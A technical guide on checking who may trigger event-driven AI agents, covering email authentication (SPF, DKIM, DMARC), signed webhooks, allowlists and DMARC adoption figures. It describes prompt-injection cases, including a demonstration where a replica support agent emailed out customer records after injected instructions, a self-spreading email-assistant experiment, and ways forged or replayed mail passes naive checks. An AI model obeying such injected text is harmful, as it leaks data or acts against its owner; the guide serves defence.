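# Checking who may trigger an AI agent: email authentication, signed webhooks and allowlists

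## Agents that start without a user, and what checking the trigger means

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a mail account, a code repository or a customer database, so it can change things as well as answer questions. Most people use agents by typing requests in a chat window. An event-triggered agent instead starts a run when an outside event occurs, such as an email arriving, a customer opening a ticket, somebody commenting on a code repository, or a server receiving a webhook (an HTTP request that one service sends to another when something happens). The event that starts the run is the trigger.

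Anyone who can cause the event can therefore start the agent. Resend's *Agent Email Inbox Skill*, documentation from an email-delivery company, warns that without proper security, anyone who knows the agent's address can send it instructions, and the agent will execute them. Operators respond by checking where an event came from and whether that source may start a run. These checks are useful, but builders easily overrate them, because a message can pass every one and still contain text that makes the agent act against its owner.

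### From event to action

Several large vendors now offer agents of this kind. Anthropic, for example, documents scheduled tasks in Claude Code, its programming agent. A task consists of a saved prompt, one or more code repositories and a set of connectors, which are links to services such as Slack or an issue tracker. The owner chooses what starts it: a schedule, an HTTP request with a secret token to the task's own web address, or an event on the code-hosting service GitHub, such as a new pull request (a proposed change to the code). In one of Anthropic's examples, a monitoring tool sends the request when errors pass a threshold and includes the text of the alert. Claude then looks up the failing code, compares it with recent changes and opens a draft pull request with a fix for the on-call engineer to start from. The feature is still in research preview, so its details may change.

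Other vendors offer similar triggers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, a company can set an agent to start on a schedule, through a call from a support tool, or with every message in a Slack channel. Users of Google's automation product, Workspace Studio, can set a flow to start when mail arrives from specific people.

The stages of a run are easiest to see with email. AgentMail's *How to Trigger an Agent When Email Arrives* contains a complete program for the mailboxes that AgentMail provides to agents. When a message arrives, AgentMail sends a webhook to a server that the builder runs. The program on that server checks the webhook's signature to confirm that AgentMail sent the request, acknowledges receipt, and starts the agent's work separately. It then builds a prompt from a fixed instruction to draft a short, polite reply and treat the email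 as untrusted, followed by the email's subject line and body. It passes the prompt to a model and emails the resulting draft to the original sender.

At this point, an agent with more tools runs in a loop. The model requests a tool call, such as a database search, and the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the prompt. The model continues from there until it requests no more tool calls.

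AgentMail's program does not check the sender against a list. By default, this kind of webhook leaves out spam and mail that AgentMail could not authenticate, but anyone with an ordinary email account can still start a run and receive the model's reply. The sample agent can only reply, so it can do little damage. AgentMail leaves it to the builder to decide how to handle injected instructions.

The more authority a run carries, the more harm an unauthorized trigger can do. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, event triggers work only with the credentials of the person who built the agent. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* warns that other people may reach data or cause actions through those credentials. Anthropic's tasks also act as their owner, so commits carry the owner's GitHub name and Slack messages come from the owner's account. A stranger whose message starts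 such an agent is starting a program with an employee's access rights.

### Three example agents

Three invented agents serve as recurring examples. The payment-approval agent in a finance department takes mail from five colleagues, matches each request to an invoice and releases the money. The repository agent works on a public software project. It starts when someone posts an issue (a bug report or a request) or a comment, and it labels issues, answers questions and proposes code changes. The support agent reads the mailbox listed on a company's website, looks up the customer's record, and replies or forwards the case. It must accept mail from anyone, because the next customer may be someone the company doesn't know.

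Zoho, a business-software vendor, makes a similar distinction in its guide *The security model for AI agent email* (2026). It would let a finance approval agent act only on instructions from listed internal addresses, and would give a support agent a broader list of known customer domains. This version of the support agent is easier to protect because its operator already knows which domains the customers write from.

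### Prompt injection and the zero-click attack

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who, without access to the recruiter's system, hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. He doubts that prompt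 injection will ever be fully prevented, and advises builders to limit what the system can do if an injection succeeds.

In ordinary phishing the victim has to open something, click something or type a password, but a zero-click attack needs no action from the victim because the agent processes the hostile message by itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the application must still index, retrieve and process the hostile text automatically. Whether an application does this is a design decision, and event-triggered agents do it by definition.

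Fortune (2025) reported what it called the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. The security company Aim Security had found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit by sending the user an email. A demonstration by another security company, Zenity, is closer to the support agent. Its researchers copied a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The original watched an inbox for client requests, looked up each client's earlier dealings and wrote to the right consultant, with no person involved. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that the researchers emailed injected instructions to the copy, which emailed back its file of account owners and then dozens of customer records from a connected Salesforce database.

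The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own replica, whose file held about ten rows, and did not breach McKinsey. Microsoft issued a fix in April 2025, two months after Zenity's report. Zenity's tests suggest that the fix mainly filters out messages that look like injections, and the researchers expect other wordings to get through. They also advise builders to list the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. This is sound advice for the payment-approval agent but nearly useless for the support agent, because a company that wants mail from new customers cannot list their addresses beforehand.

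### Four questions about one message

NIST, the US standards institute, lists several definitions of authentication in its glossary, including "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device". Another entry defines authorization as a right or permission to access a system resource. For an event-triggered agent, authentication means establishing which domain, service or account an event came from. Authorization means deciding whether that source may start the agent, and for what. Builders often confuse the two, and often assume that a message that passes both checks is harmless. It helps to consider authentication, authorization and the safety of the message separately.

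| Question | What the builder can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which domain or service sent this? | SPF, DKIM and DMARC for email; the signature on a webhook | Which person at that domain, or behind that service, wrote the text |
| Which person or account wrote it? | The platform's record of accounts and their roles | Whether the account's owner still controls it |
| May that source start the agent? | An allowlist, the list of the only sources permitted to do so | Whether this particular message is honest |
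| Is the content safe to act on? | None of the above | Everything |

The difference between verifying a domain and verifying a person matters most for email. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) specifies how the owner of the domain in the From address enables receivers to validate the use of that domain. When the payment-approval agent receives mail that passes, its operator learns that the use of the company's domain was authorized. Mail from any employee can pass, and so can mail from an intruder who has taken over an employee's account. The check does not assess the message itself.

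Webhooks have the same gap. GitHub documents a way for Jira, a ticketing system, to start an agent in a repository by sending a request with a secret token and the ticket's number and summary. The token shows that the request came from a system that somebody gave the token to. But the summary was written by whoever filed the ticket, and on a public tracker that can be anyone. Similarly, AgentMail's signature proves that AgentMail sent the webhook, but not who wrote the email.

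The repository agent's trigger is easier to check than the other two, because GitHub records which account wrote a comment and whether that account belongs to an owner, member or collaborator of the project. A company that receives mail from outside has no comparable record, and depends on each sending domain to stop its users from sending mail as one another.

An allowlist is only as reliable as the authentication it depends on. If a program compares the From line with five permitted addresses but never checks the domain, it admits anyone who types in one of those addresses. A source can also be identified without being authorized to act, and researchers have begun to test this case on models. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) describes an experiment in which several cooperating agents received different versions of a claim. One version identified its source but carried no authorization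 to act, and another had correctly formatted metadata that conferred no authority. The experiment also treated truth separately from authorization, so a proof that allowed an action did not count as evidence that the claim behind it was true.

The payment-approval agent remains exposed to hostile content even when its operator has done everything right. Suppose one of the five colleagues forwards a supplier's invoice that includes a sentence addressed to the agent. The domain check passes, the colleague's address is on the list, and the colleague really did send the message. The supplier's sentence is relayed text, which means that one party wrote it and it reached the agent inside a message from another, verified party.

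Anyone may start a run of the support agent. Authentication is still useful there, because authorization also covers what each source may start the agent for. The operator can let the agent answer general questions from any address but discuss an account only with the address on file for it, and only if the message passes the email authentication checks. These checks don't make the content of either kind of message more trustworthy.

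### What the agent reads after it starts

All four questions about the trigger also apply to everything the agent reads later in the same run. Sometimes the trigger is legitimate and the attack comes entirely from the later material. In *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, a user asks an agent to check five recent emails and reply. The user and the request are both genuine, so no check on the trigger would catch the attack. The attack is in an email disguised as a notice from a security team, which the agent receives as the result of a tool call.

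A schedule can also start an agent in place of a user. In another of Anthropic's examples, a task runs every weeknight, reads the issues opened since the last run, labels them and assigns owners. Outsiders cannot forge the scheduled trigger, but on a public project the task still reads text from every stranger who opened an issue.

Anthropic separates the trigger from the content. A trigger shows only that an authorized session stored the prompt beforehand, and it does not count as approval for anything the agent does during the run. Text that arrives with an HTTP request, such as the alert in the monitoring example, reaches Claude in a block that labels it as untrusted data and tells Claude not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt says otherwise. Anthropic's reason is that anybody who holds the token can send text. Copilot Studio separates the two less. Its trigger delivers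 a single message that can hold both the event's data and the builder's instructions, and for a new database row the default instruction is "Use content from Body". If an outsider filled in the row, the agent has been told to use an outsider's text, but not how to use it. Labels like Anthropic's are an improvement on that, though David C counts such marking among the techniques that make injection harder and warns against any product that claims to stop it.

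Under Zoho's scheme, mail from unlisted senders doesn't start an agent, but the mailbox can still receive and keep it. If the payment-approval agent later searches the mailbox for an earlier exchange about an invoice, it may retrieve one of those messages, because the allowlist doesn't filter search results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an experiment called Morris-II that relied on such a delay. An email assistant stored a poisoned message, retrieved it later as background for a new email, and copied the hostile instructions into what it wrote, where the next assistant could read them. The experiment used a controlled system and old mail from Enron employees, and it did not show the attack spreading through public email.

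GitHub lets the author of an agentic workflow, its term for a repository automation that includes a model, set what starts the agent separately from what it can read. A setting called the integrity filter selects issues and comments based on the role of the person who wrote them. On public repositories, the filter by default removes content from anyone who is not an owner, member or collaborator before the model receives it. A workflow that sorts issues from the general public cannot work that way, so its author has to switch the filter off. The repository agent needs this exception, so even when a long-time maintainer starts it with a comment, the issue it reads may come from an account created that morning.

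## Checking an email's sender with SPF, DKIM and DMARC

SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers, doesn't check the address in an email's From line, so any server can send a message with any address there. Three later protocols, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, partly fix this with records that a domain's owner publishes in DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names. An SPF record lists the servers that may send mail for the domain. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message. DMARC checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the From line.

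RFC 9989, edited by Herr and Levine, is the current definition of DMARC. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards for email, issued it in May 2026 to replace RFC 7489 from 2015. Older libraries and guides still follow RFC 7489.

### One message with two sender addresses

Suppose that the payment-approval agent's company owns example.com and keeps the agent's mailbox with an outside mail service, at an address under agents.example.com. Dana, one of the five colleagues, asks the agent to release an invoice. In shortened form, the receiving server gets this:

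```
Connecting server:  192.0.2.25
Envelope sender:    bounce@mail.example.com
DKIM-Signature:     d=example.com; s=k1; h=from:to:subject:date; bh=...; b=...
From:               Dana Ruiz <dana@example.com>
To:                 payments@agents.example.com
Subject:            Please release invoice 4471
```

The envelope sender is the address that the sending server gives in SMTP's MAIL FROM command, before it transmits the message. Reports of failed delivery go to this address. The From header is part of the message, and mail programs display it. The two addresses often differ for legitimate reasons, as they do here because Dana's company collects delivery failures at a separate address.

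DMARC uses only SPF's result for the envelope sender. The receiving server looks up the SPF record for the envelope sender's domain, mail.example.com. The record might read `v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.0/24 -all`, which authorizes the 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2 and makes SPF fail for all others. Many domain owners use `~all` instead of `-all`, which produces a weaker "softfail". Dana's message comes from 192.0.2.25, so SPF passes for mail.example.com. The server has not yet looked at the From header.

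DKIM checks a signature carried in the message. Dana's mail server computes a hash of the body, a short fingerprint that changes if the body changes, and puts it in the `bh` field. It then uses a private key to sign that hash and the headers listed under `h`. The receiving server fetches the public key published at `k1._domainkey.example.com`, a name built from the selector `k1` and the domain in the `d` field. It then recomputes the hash and verifies the signature in `b`. A pass shows that a system with access to example.com's private key signed the message and that the signed parts have not changed since. The signature must cover the From header, but the signer chooses most of the other headers. Selectors let a domain publish several keys, such as one for each mail service it uses.

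DMARC connects these results to Dana's address. The server takes example.com from the From header and finds a policy record at `_dmarc.example.com`, such as `v=DMARC1; p=reject`. It then compares the From domain with each domain that passed SPF or DKIM. To align, the two must be identical in strict mode or share an organizational domain in relaxed mode, which is the default. The organizational domain is the highest domain in the name that is still under the same management. A message passes DMARC if its From domain has a policy record and at least one authenticated domain aligns with it.

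Dana's message qualifies through both DKIM and SPF. The DKIM domain is identical to the From domain, and the SPF domain, mail.example.com, shares the organizational domain example.com with the From domain. If the company's record contained `aspf=s`, which requires strict alignment for SPF, the SPF result would no longer count, but the message would still pass because of DKIM. Herr and Levine report that nearly all domain owners find relaxed mode sufficient.

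Receivers used to find the organizational domain with a downloaded list of public suffixes such as .com and .co.uk. Under the new specification they query DNS instead, moving up the name one label at a time and making at most eight queries. For mail.example.com they look for policy records at that name, at example.com and at .com, and normally settle on the shortest name that has one. An agent builder should leave this step to the mail service or a maintained library, because if software picks a parent that is too high, relaxed alignment can accept mail from a sender who controls another domain under that parent.

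### A forged message that passes SPF

Now suppose that a stranger who owns example.net sends the agent a message with Dana's address in the From header. The envelope sender is an address at example.net, and the stranger has published an SPF record there that lists the stranger's own server. The receiving server records this result:

```
Authentication-Results: mx.agents.example.com;
  spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=example.net;
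  dkim=none;
  dmarc=fail header.from=example.com
```

The SPF pass is correct, because the server may send mail for example.net, but it doesn't show that the server may send mail for example.com. The stranger could also add a valid DKIM signature for example.net, and the message would still fail DMARC, because example.net doesn't align with example.com, the domain in the From header. A program that looks only for `spf=pass` or `dkim=pass` and then reads Dana's address from the From header will start the agent on this message.

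Alignment also causes some legitimate mail to fail DMARC, because domain owners have no generally accepted way to publish a list of outside domains that may sign or send for them. If Dana's company hires a service to send invoices and the service uses only its own domain for the envelope and the signature, the invoices fail. The company can fix this by having the service sign with a key under example.com.

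### What a pass covers

A DMARC pass shows that the domain's owner authorized its use. It doesn't show who sent the message or that the message can be trusted, so receivers may still quarantine or reject mail that passes. For Dana's message, the pass covers example.com but not the part of her address before the @ sign.

Herr and Levine explicitly leave out of scope the authentication of anything other than domains, the analysis of content, and the evaluation of any header except From. They also exclude visually similar domains and attacks on the display name, the "Dana Ruiz" in front of the address. Because Reply-To isn't evaluated, a message can have a verified From address and a Reply-To address somewhere else, so the support agent should send account details to the verified address and ignore Reply-To.

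Some standards identify individual people. S/MIME, for example, lets each user sign mail with a personal key. DMARC's designers considered S/MIME but left it out because DMARC authenticates domains rather than individual users, and because distributing keys across the whole internet is cumbersome. Neither reason matters much for five known colleagues in one finance department, so a company that wants proof of the person as well as the domain could require S/MIME signatures on payment requests.

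### Why the sender's policy is not enough

The `p` value in a DMARC record shows how the domain owner wants receivers to handle mail that fails the DMARC check, but receivers decide whether to comply. `none` means the owner states no preference, `quarantine` means the owner considers such mail suspicious, and `reject` means the owner considers the failure a clear sign that the use of the domain is invalid.

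Even a `reject` policy doesn't guarantee that receivers will reject a message that fails DMARC. In their discussion of enforcement, Herr and Levine advise that receivers "SHOULD NOT" reject a message solely because of this policy, which in standards language allows exceptions. Their later passages on forwarding and conformance make the rule absolute with "MUST NOT". A receiver with no other evidence about the message must treat the policy as `quarantine`, because legitimate mail often fails DMARC after passing through a forwarder or mailing list. They also concede that few receivers take such precautions and that many do reject this mail. A builder therefore can't predict whether a provider will refuse a forged message from a domain with `p=reject` or put it in the spam folder.

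Domain owners also have good reasons to publish a weaker policy. They usually start with `none` and read the reports that receivers send back to find legitimate servers they had forgotten, which can take many months. According to the specification, domains whose users post to mailing lists should not publish `reject` unless they first test `none` for at least a month and then `quarantine` for as long again. Owners can also add `t=y` to ask receivers to apply the policy one level lower during testing. Some owners never move beyond `none`, and the next section gives figures. Receivers must not change how they handle mail because of a `none` policy, so a forged message from such a domain can still reach the inbox.

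This is a reasonable compromise for a human reader, because losing honest mail does harm and the reader may notice a forgery. For an unattended agent with access to payments, accepting a forged message is worse than ignoring an honest one, because the company may lose the money, whereas Dana can simply ask again. The agent should therefore start only on a DMARC pass, whatever policy the sender's domain publishes. This is compatible with the rule against rejecting mail, because the message can stay in the mailbox for a person to read.

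### Which result to trust

Receiving servers commonly record their results in a header called Authentication-Results. *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (Kucherawy, 2019) defines the header's format. The header's value begins with an identifier for the server or organization that ran the checks (mx.agents.example.com in the forged example), followed by each method and its result.

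Anyone can add such a header to a message before sending it, including one with the recipient's own identifier and passing results. The receiving server must therefore delete incoming headers that carry its organization's identifier before it adds its own. Kucherawy advises against interpreting the header until an administrator has confirmed that the server adds it and removes forgeries. Even then, a program should accept only headers whose identifiers are on a configured list, which starts empty.

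The header's position helps because servers add new results at the top of the message, though some servers reorder headers. Results inside attached messages don't count. If Dana forwards a supplier's email as an attachment, the attachment may contain an Authentication-Results header from an earlier delivery, or one that the supplier typed. A program that searches the entire raw message for `dmarc=pass` could find it there and apply it to the wrong sender.

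### What mail services give the program

Many inbound-mail services run the checks and pass the results on as separate fields. One example is Amazon SES, the mail service of Amazon's cloud division AWS. AWS's *Contents of notifications for Amazon SES email receiving* lists separate verdicts for SPF, DKIM and DMARC, each with the value PASS, FAIL, GRAY or PROCESSING_FAILED. The field `source` holds the envelope sender, and the From header appears in a separate group of common headers. The program has to take the address from the field that the verdict covers. If it combines an SPF verdict with a From address, it will accept the forged message described above.

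For DMARC, AWS returns GRAY when SPF or DKIM passed but the sending domain has no DMARC policy or has `p=none`. Under RFC 9989, aligned mail from a domain with `p=none` is a pass. The AWS definition doesn't mention alignment, so it also seems to cover a forged message that passes SPF for the attacker's domain. AWS's *Sample incoming email event* shows a message with PASS for both SPF and DKIM and GRAY for DMARC, so a builder will see GRAY in ordinary mail. The DKIM verdict is more useful in that case, because AWS returns GRAY for DKIM when the signing domain doesn't match the From domain, so a DKIM PASS implies that the two match. A builder who must accept mail from domains with no DMARC policy or with `p=none` can require a DKIM PASS and confirm with test messages that the service behaves as documented.

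Copying sample code is risky here. One of AWS's examples, a spam filter, stops a message when its SPF, DKIM, spam or virus verdict is FAIL. This is a sensible way to catch obvious spam, but the filter doesn't check the DMARC verdict, and it lets GRAY and PROCESSING_FAILED through. The forged message, which passes SPF and has no DKIM signature, would get past both authentication checks.

Other services provide different fields. SendGrid's *Setting Up The Inbound Parse Webhook* describes a field with the SPF result, which alone can't establish the From domain. SendGrid's Go library, documented on pkg.go.dev, also gives the program the message's headers, with a warning that SendGrid has not processed their values. The library stores one value per header name, so a program can't rely on seeing two Authentication-Results headers separately. The payload described in Webhook Relay's *Email webhook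 payload* includes SPF, DKIM and DMARC results but omits empty fields, so the program must handle missing results. Gmail's API returns the message headers as a list, and Microsoft Graph returns them in a property called `internetMessageHeaders`, which the program has to request by name.

### From result to decision

The program that receives the event should do the following before it passes anything to the model:

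1. Confirm that the event really came from the mail service, by checking the webhook's signature.
2. Take the DMARC result from the service's own field, or from an Authentication-Results header with the configured identifier.
3. Read the From header and stop unless it contains exactly one address. DMARC does not cover messages with several From domains, and attackers have used them to avoid the check.
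4. Confirm that the result is `pass` and that it applies to the domain in that address.
5. Compare the address with the list of permitted senders.

In step 4, the program should test whether the result equals `pass`. If it only checks for `fail`, it will accept every other value, including an error or a missing field. RFC 9989 defines five results, and the table below adds a case for when no result arrives. The actions in the table are recommendations for two of the example agents.

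| DMARC result | Meaning | Payment-approval agent | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pass` | The From domain has a policy record and an aligned SPF or DKIM pass | Continue to the list of permitted senders | May discuss the account on file for this address |
| `fail` | A policy record exists, but nothing aligns | Do not start; alert a person | Do not reply; leave it to a person |
| `none` | The From domain has no policy record | Do not start | Answer general questions only |
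| `temperror` | A passing fault, such as an unreachable DNS server | Hold the message and check again | Hold the message and check again |
| `permerror` | A lasting fault, such as a malformed policy record | Do not start; tell the domain's owner | Answer general questions only |
| No result | The service ran no check or did not pass it on | Do not start; look for a fault in the set-up | Do not start until someone has fixed the fault |

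The support agent should not reply to a message that fails authentication, because if the address is forged, the reply would go to its owner, who may never have written to the company. Some failed messages will be from real customers whose mail went through a forwarder, so a person should review them.

SPF and DKIM still work when DMARC returns `none` because the sender's domain has no DMARC record. A payment team with one important supplier could therefore accept a valid DKIM signature whose domain is identical to the supplier's From domain. The builder should make this exception only for a named domain, because an attacker can choose to impersonate a domain that has no record.

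When a DNS query fails temporarily, RFC 9989 lets the receiver either deliver the message or refuse it for the moment so that the sending server tries again. A builder who runs the mail server should choose the temporary refusal, because accepting messages on an error would let an attacker who can block DNS replies bypass the check. If a mail service has already delivered the message, the program can check the DKIM signature again later, provided it kept the original message and the domain still publishes the key. Repeating the SPF check also requires the address of the connecting server.

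### One service's default

AgentMail's *Why are my emails not showing up?* describes a default that differs from this table for both failed and missing results. AgentMail drops a message if SPF or DKIM explicitly fails. It does not notify the sender, whose mail server may still report a successful delivery. If the results are missing, AgentMail delivers the message with the label "unauthenticated" and sends a separate type of event, which a builder has to subscribe to.

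AgentMail also drops messages that fail DMARC, unless the sender's policy is `none`. Under these rules, a forged message from a domain with `p=none` could arrive as authenticated if it passes SPF for the attacker's own domain and has no DKIM signature. This is a reading of the documented rules, and other filters may catch such a message in practice. AgentMail states that SPF and DKIM prove that a server may send for the domain in the From address, but that is true only when the domain they check aligns with the From domain. A builder should still have the program check for a DMARC pass.

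The same default is stricter than DMARC for forwarded mail. If a customer's message reaches the support agent through a forwarding address, SPF may fail because the forwarder's server is not on the customer's list, while the DKIM signature remains valid. The message then passes DMARC, but AgentMail's rules drop it because one check failed, so the company never sees it and the customer gets no error.

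### How the checks go wrong

The table below gives typical results for several situations, assuming that the From domain has a policy record except where the table notes otherwise.

| Situation | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forwarder relays a signed message | Fail, or pass for the forwarder's domain | Pass | Pass |
| A forwarder relays an unsigned message | Fail, or pass for the forwarder's domain | None | Fail |
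| A mailing list adds a footer and keeps the From address | Pass for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |
| A mailing list puts its own address in the From header | Pass for the list's domain | Pass for the list's domain, if it signs | Pass for the list's domain |
| A stranger forges a colleague's address and indirect routing lets it in | Fail or softfail | None | Fail, or none if the domain has no record |
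| A stranger sends through a server that an over-broad SPF record includes | Pass | None | Pass |
| Somebody replays a signed message | Fail, or pass for another domain | Pass | Pass |

Legitimate forwarded mail usually passes DMARC if the original sender signed it with DKIM. RFC 9989 therefore forbids domains with `p=reject` from relying on SPF alone. An agent builder should likewise not require an SPF pass in addition to DMARC, and should ask regular correspondents to sign their mail with DKIM.

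Many mailing lists change the subject or add a footer, which breaks the DKIM signature. List software works around this by rewriting the From address, for example from bob@example.com to an address at the list's own domain that contains Bob's. The message then passes DMARC for the list's domain, but this doesn't verify that Bob sent it. If the operator permits the list's address, anyone who can post there can start the agent. Developers have worked for a decade on ways for lists to leave the From address alone, including the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), but none is in wide use. The simplest fix is to keep mailing lists off the allowlist.

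In January 2026 Microsoft described phishing campaigns that forge internal mail at companies whose MX records, the DNS entries that direct incoming mail, do not point straight to Microsoft 365. Mail to these companies goes first to their own server or to an outside filtering service. If the administrator has not configured that link properly, Microsoft 365 can't check for spoofing correctly. In one example, Microsoft 365 delivered a message whose header showed SPF and DMARC failures, followed by `action=none`. In another, the failed message went to the spam folder.

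One of these campaigns tried to get companies to pay fake invoices. A message to an accounting department had the department's own address in both the To and From fields, with the chief executive's name as the display name. It contained a fake earlier exchange about the payment, and most messages in the campaign included an invoice, a tax form and a bank letter. DMARC returned `none`, and the message reached the inbox. An agent that treated every message in the inbox as verified would have received a request much like the ones it handles every day.

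In Microsoft's headers for such mail, the InternalOrgSender field is True because the address belongs to the company, while other fields show that the message arrived from outside and that its sender was anonymous. A program that treats InternalOrgSender as proof that a colleague sent the message will accept the forgery. Microsoft advises administrators to configure the link between the systems, publish a DMARC policy of `reject` and end SPF records with a hard fail. However, RFC 9989 cautions about using `reject` for domains whose users post to mailing lists. Requiring a DMARC pass protects the agent whether or not the domain publishes `reject`, since none of Microsoft's examples passes DMARC.

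Routing can also keep legitimate mail from reaching the agent. If a company uses Google Workspace and puts its AgentMail inbox on a subdomain, as in Dana's example, Google may deliver her message internally, so it never reaches AgentMail. The only symptom is the missing message. AgentMail recommends a routing rule that sends the subdomain's mail to its external servers. When colleagues and the agent share one mail system, their messages may have no DMARC result because they never pass through the server that runs the checks. The builder then needs the mail system's own record of which account submitted the message.

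**Broad SPF records.** Receivers enforced SPF loosely for years, so many domain owners published records that cover very large network ranges. Anyone who can send through one of those networks may be able to get an aligned SPF pass. A warning sign is a DMARC pass based on SPF alone, from a server the domain doesn't normally use. Domain owners can narrow the record, or mark a doubtful source with the `?` qualifier so that it no longer yields a pass. The working group that produced RFC 9989 discussed removing SPF from DMARC but did not reach consensus. An agent builder can still choose not to rely on SPF and require an aligned DKIM pass for actions such as payments.

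Relaxed alignment creates a similar weakness. If a company delegates a subdomain's DNS to a contractor, the contractor can publish an SPF record there and send mail that passes DMARC with the parent domain in the From header. The authentication results will show an SPF pass for a subdomain that the builder doesn't recognize. Strict alignment prevents this, but the company must first make sure its own services send and sign with domains that exactly match the From domain.

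**DKIM replay.** A DKIM signature isn't tied to the connection that delivered the message, as Kucherawy points out. The signature therefore stays valid after forwarding, and anyone who holds a signed message can send it again. They can't alter the signed parts, but they can choose when the message arrives and who receives it. The payment-approval agent might get Dana's request twice, or get a message she wrote to somebody else. Replay and forwarding produce the same results in the table, so no rule based on those results alone can block one and allow the other.

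The program has to handle replay itself. It can store each signature it has processed and refuse a repeat. It can store only the Message-ID header instead if the signature covers that header. Otherwise, anyone can change it. The program can also refuse old messages, using the signature's timestamp or expiry date if the signer included one. It can also check that the signed To header contains the agent's address. For payments, the most reliable measure is to pay each invoice only once, however many requests arrive.

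DKIM's optional `l` tag lets the signer cover only the first part of the body. Anyone can add text after that point without breaking the signature, and an agent may read the added text as an instruction. A builder should ignore signatures that use this tag.

**Spam folders.** Under RFC 9989, a receiver may put mail that fails DMARC in the spam folder, even if the sender's domain has `p=reject`. People rarely look there, but an agent with access to the whole mailbox may include it in a search. A sign of this is an answer or action based on a message that nobody in the company remembers seeing. The builder should block the agent's access to the spam folder and store the authentication result with each message, so that later searches can apply the same rule as the trigger.

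Some mail connectors return only the sender, subject and body, so the agent sees Dana's name and address but no authentication result. Asking the model whether the message looks authentic does not replace the check. The builder can run the check earlier, in a mail rule or a small program that reads the full headers, and move only verified messages into a folder that the agent can open. The text that reaches the model should contain the verified address without the display name, since the sender can put any name there.

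## How many domains are protected, and how much spoofing gets through

Mail from a domain without a DMARC record in DNS cannot trigger an agent that requires a DMARC pass. These records are public, so anyone can check a list of domains and count how many have one. Companies and researchers did this repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and the share with a record ranged from 15% to 78%.

### Domains with a record, and domains that enforce it

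Most of these scans start from a list of the most popular websites. Chenard (2026), in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, describes how Palisade, which he runs, scanned the top 100,000. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the top 1.8 million, and DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) about 5.5 million. *From Matrix to Metrics*, by Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports on daily scans of a top-100,000 list from April to December 2025.

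Other samples come from a particular group of organisations. Valimail (2026) counts the domains it tracks, more than 7.2 million according to DMARCguard's *DMARC enforcement gap*, which also gives a result for 73.3 million domains from Red Sift, another DMARC company. The *DMARC Benchmark Report* (2026) from Guardian360, a security company, covers organisations connected with the company, and *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) covers 129 French organisations.

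| Source | Date | Sample | With a DMARC record | At enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chenard (Palisade) | August 2026 | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 58.1% | 37.2% |
| Länge and colleagues | April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 55.6% | 25.8% |
| EasyDMARC | Early 2026 | Top 1.8 million | 52.1% | 22.9% |
| DMARCguard | February 2026 | 5.5 million ranked domains | 30.4% | 12.8% |
| Red Sift, as cited by DMARCguard | December 2025 | 73.3 million | 14.9% | 2.5% (`reject` only) |
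| Valimail | February 2026 | Domains that Valimail tracks | 78% | 42% |
| Guardian360 | April 2026 | 10,833 domains | 74.2% | 44.5% |
| *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* | March 2026 | 129 organisations | 71% | 40% |

The last column is a share of all the domains in the sample. Chenard reports that 64.0% of the domains with a record enforce it, or 37.2% of all the domains scanned. Valimail and DMARCguard both report a figure of 42%, but Valimail's is a share of all its domains, while DMARCguard's is a share of only those with a record.

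Popularity accounts for much of the spread. DMARCguard found DMARC records at 62.5% of the top 10,000 domains, twice the share in its full list. Popular domains are also more likely to enforce their policy. In Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026), among domains that publish a record, 83.4% of those in the top 1,000 enforce their policy, against 57.4% of those ranked between 90,000 and 100,000. Valimail's figure is high because companies that a DMARC vendor tracks are more likely than others to have DMARC.

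Definitions of enforcement differ too. A domain owner can set `reject` for the domain itself and `none` for its subdomains with the separate `sp` tag. An attacker can then invent a subdomain, such as support.example.com, and forge mail from it. Länge and colleagues count such a domain as unprotected. They also discount records that apply the policy to only a percentage of failing messages, which the older DMARC standard allowed. In their sample, 16.1% of domains had `p=reject`, but only 14.7% applied it to all mail and all subdomains. This stricter definition probably explains part of the gap between their enforcement figure and Palisade's, and the sixteen months between the two scans may explain more of it.

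All but two of the rows come from companies that sell DMARC or other security services, and they benefit if readers find the gap alarming. The Karlsruhe scan is a useful check on them: its share of domains with a record rose to 58.4% by December 2025, almost the same as Palisade's figure eight months later, so the vendors' counts of records look sound for popular domains. Counts of the whole internet are less reliable. *Updated DMARC Statistics Published* (Jones, 2026) explains that DMARC.org, an industry information site, left its totals unchanged for several years because surges of up to millions of records would appear and then often mostly disappear.

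A popular website's domain may not send email. Palisade found mail servers for only 72,437 of 99,310 domains. Chenard also reports results by mail system, adjusted for rank, which are closer to what a business would see among its contacts. Of the domains that receive mail through Microsoft 365, 89.4% had a record, compared with 80.6% of those on Google Workspace. He cautions that the differences don't show that a provider causes better authentication, since the domain's owner has to publish the policy in either case.

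### Broken and over-broad SPF records

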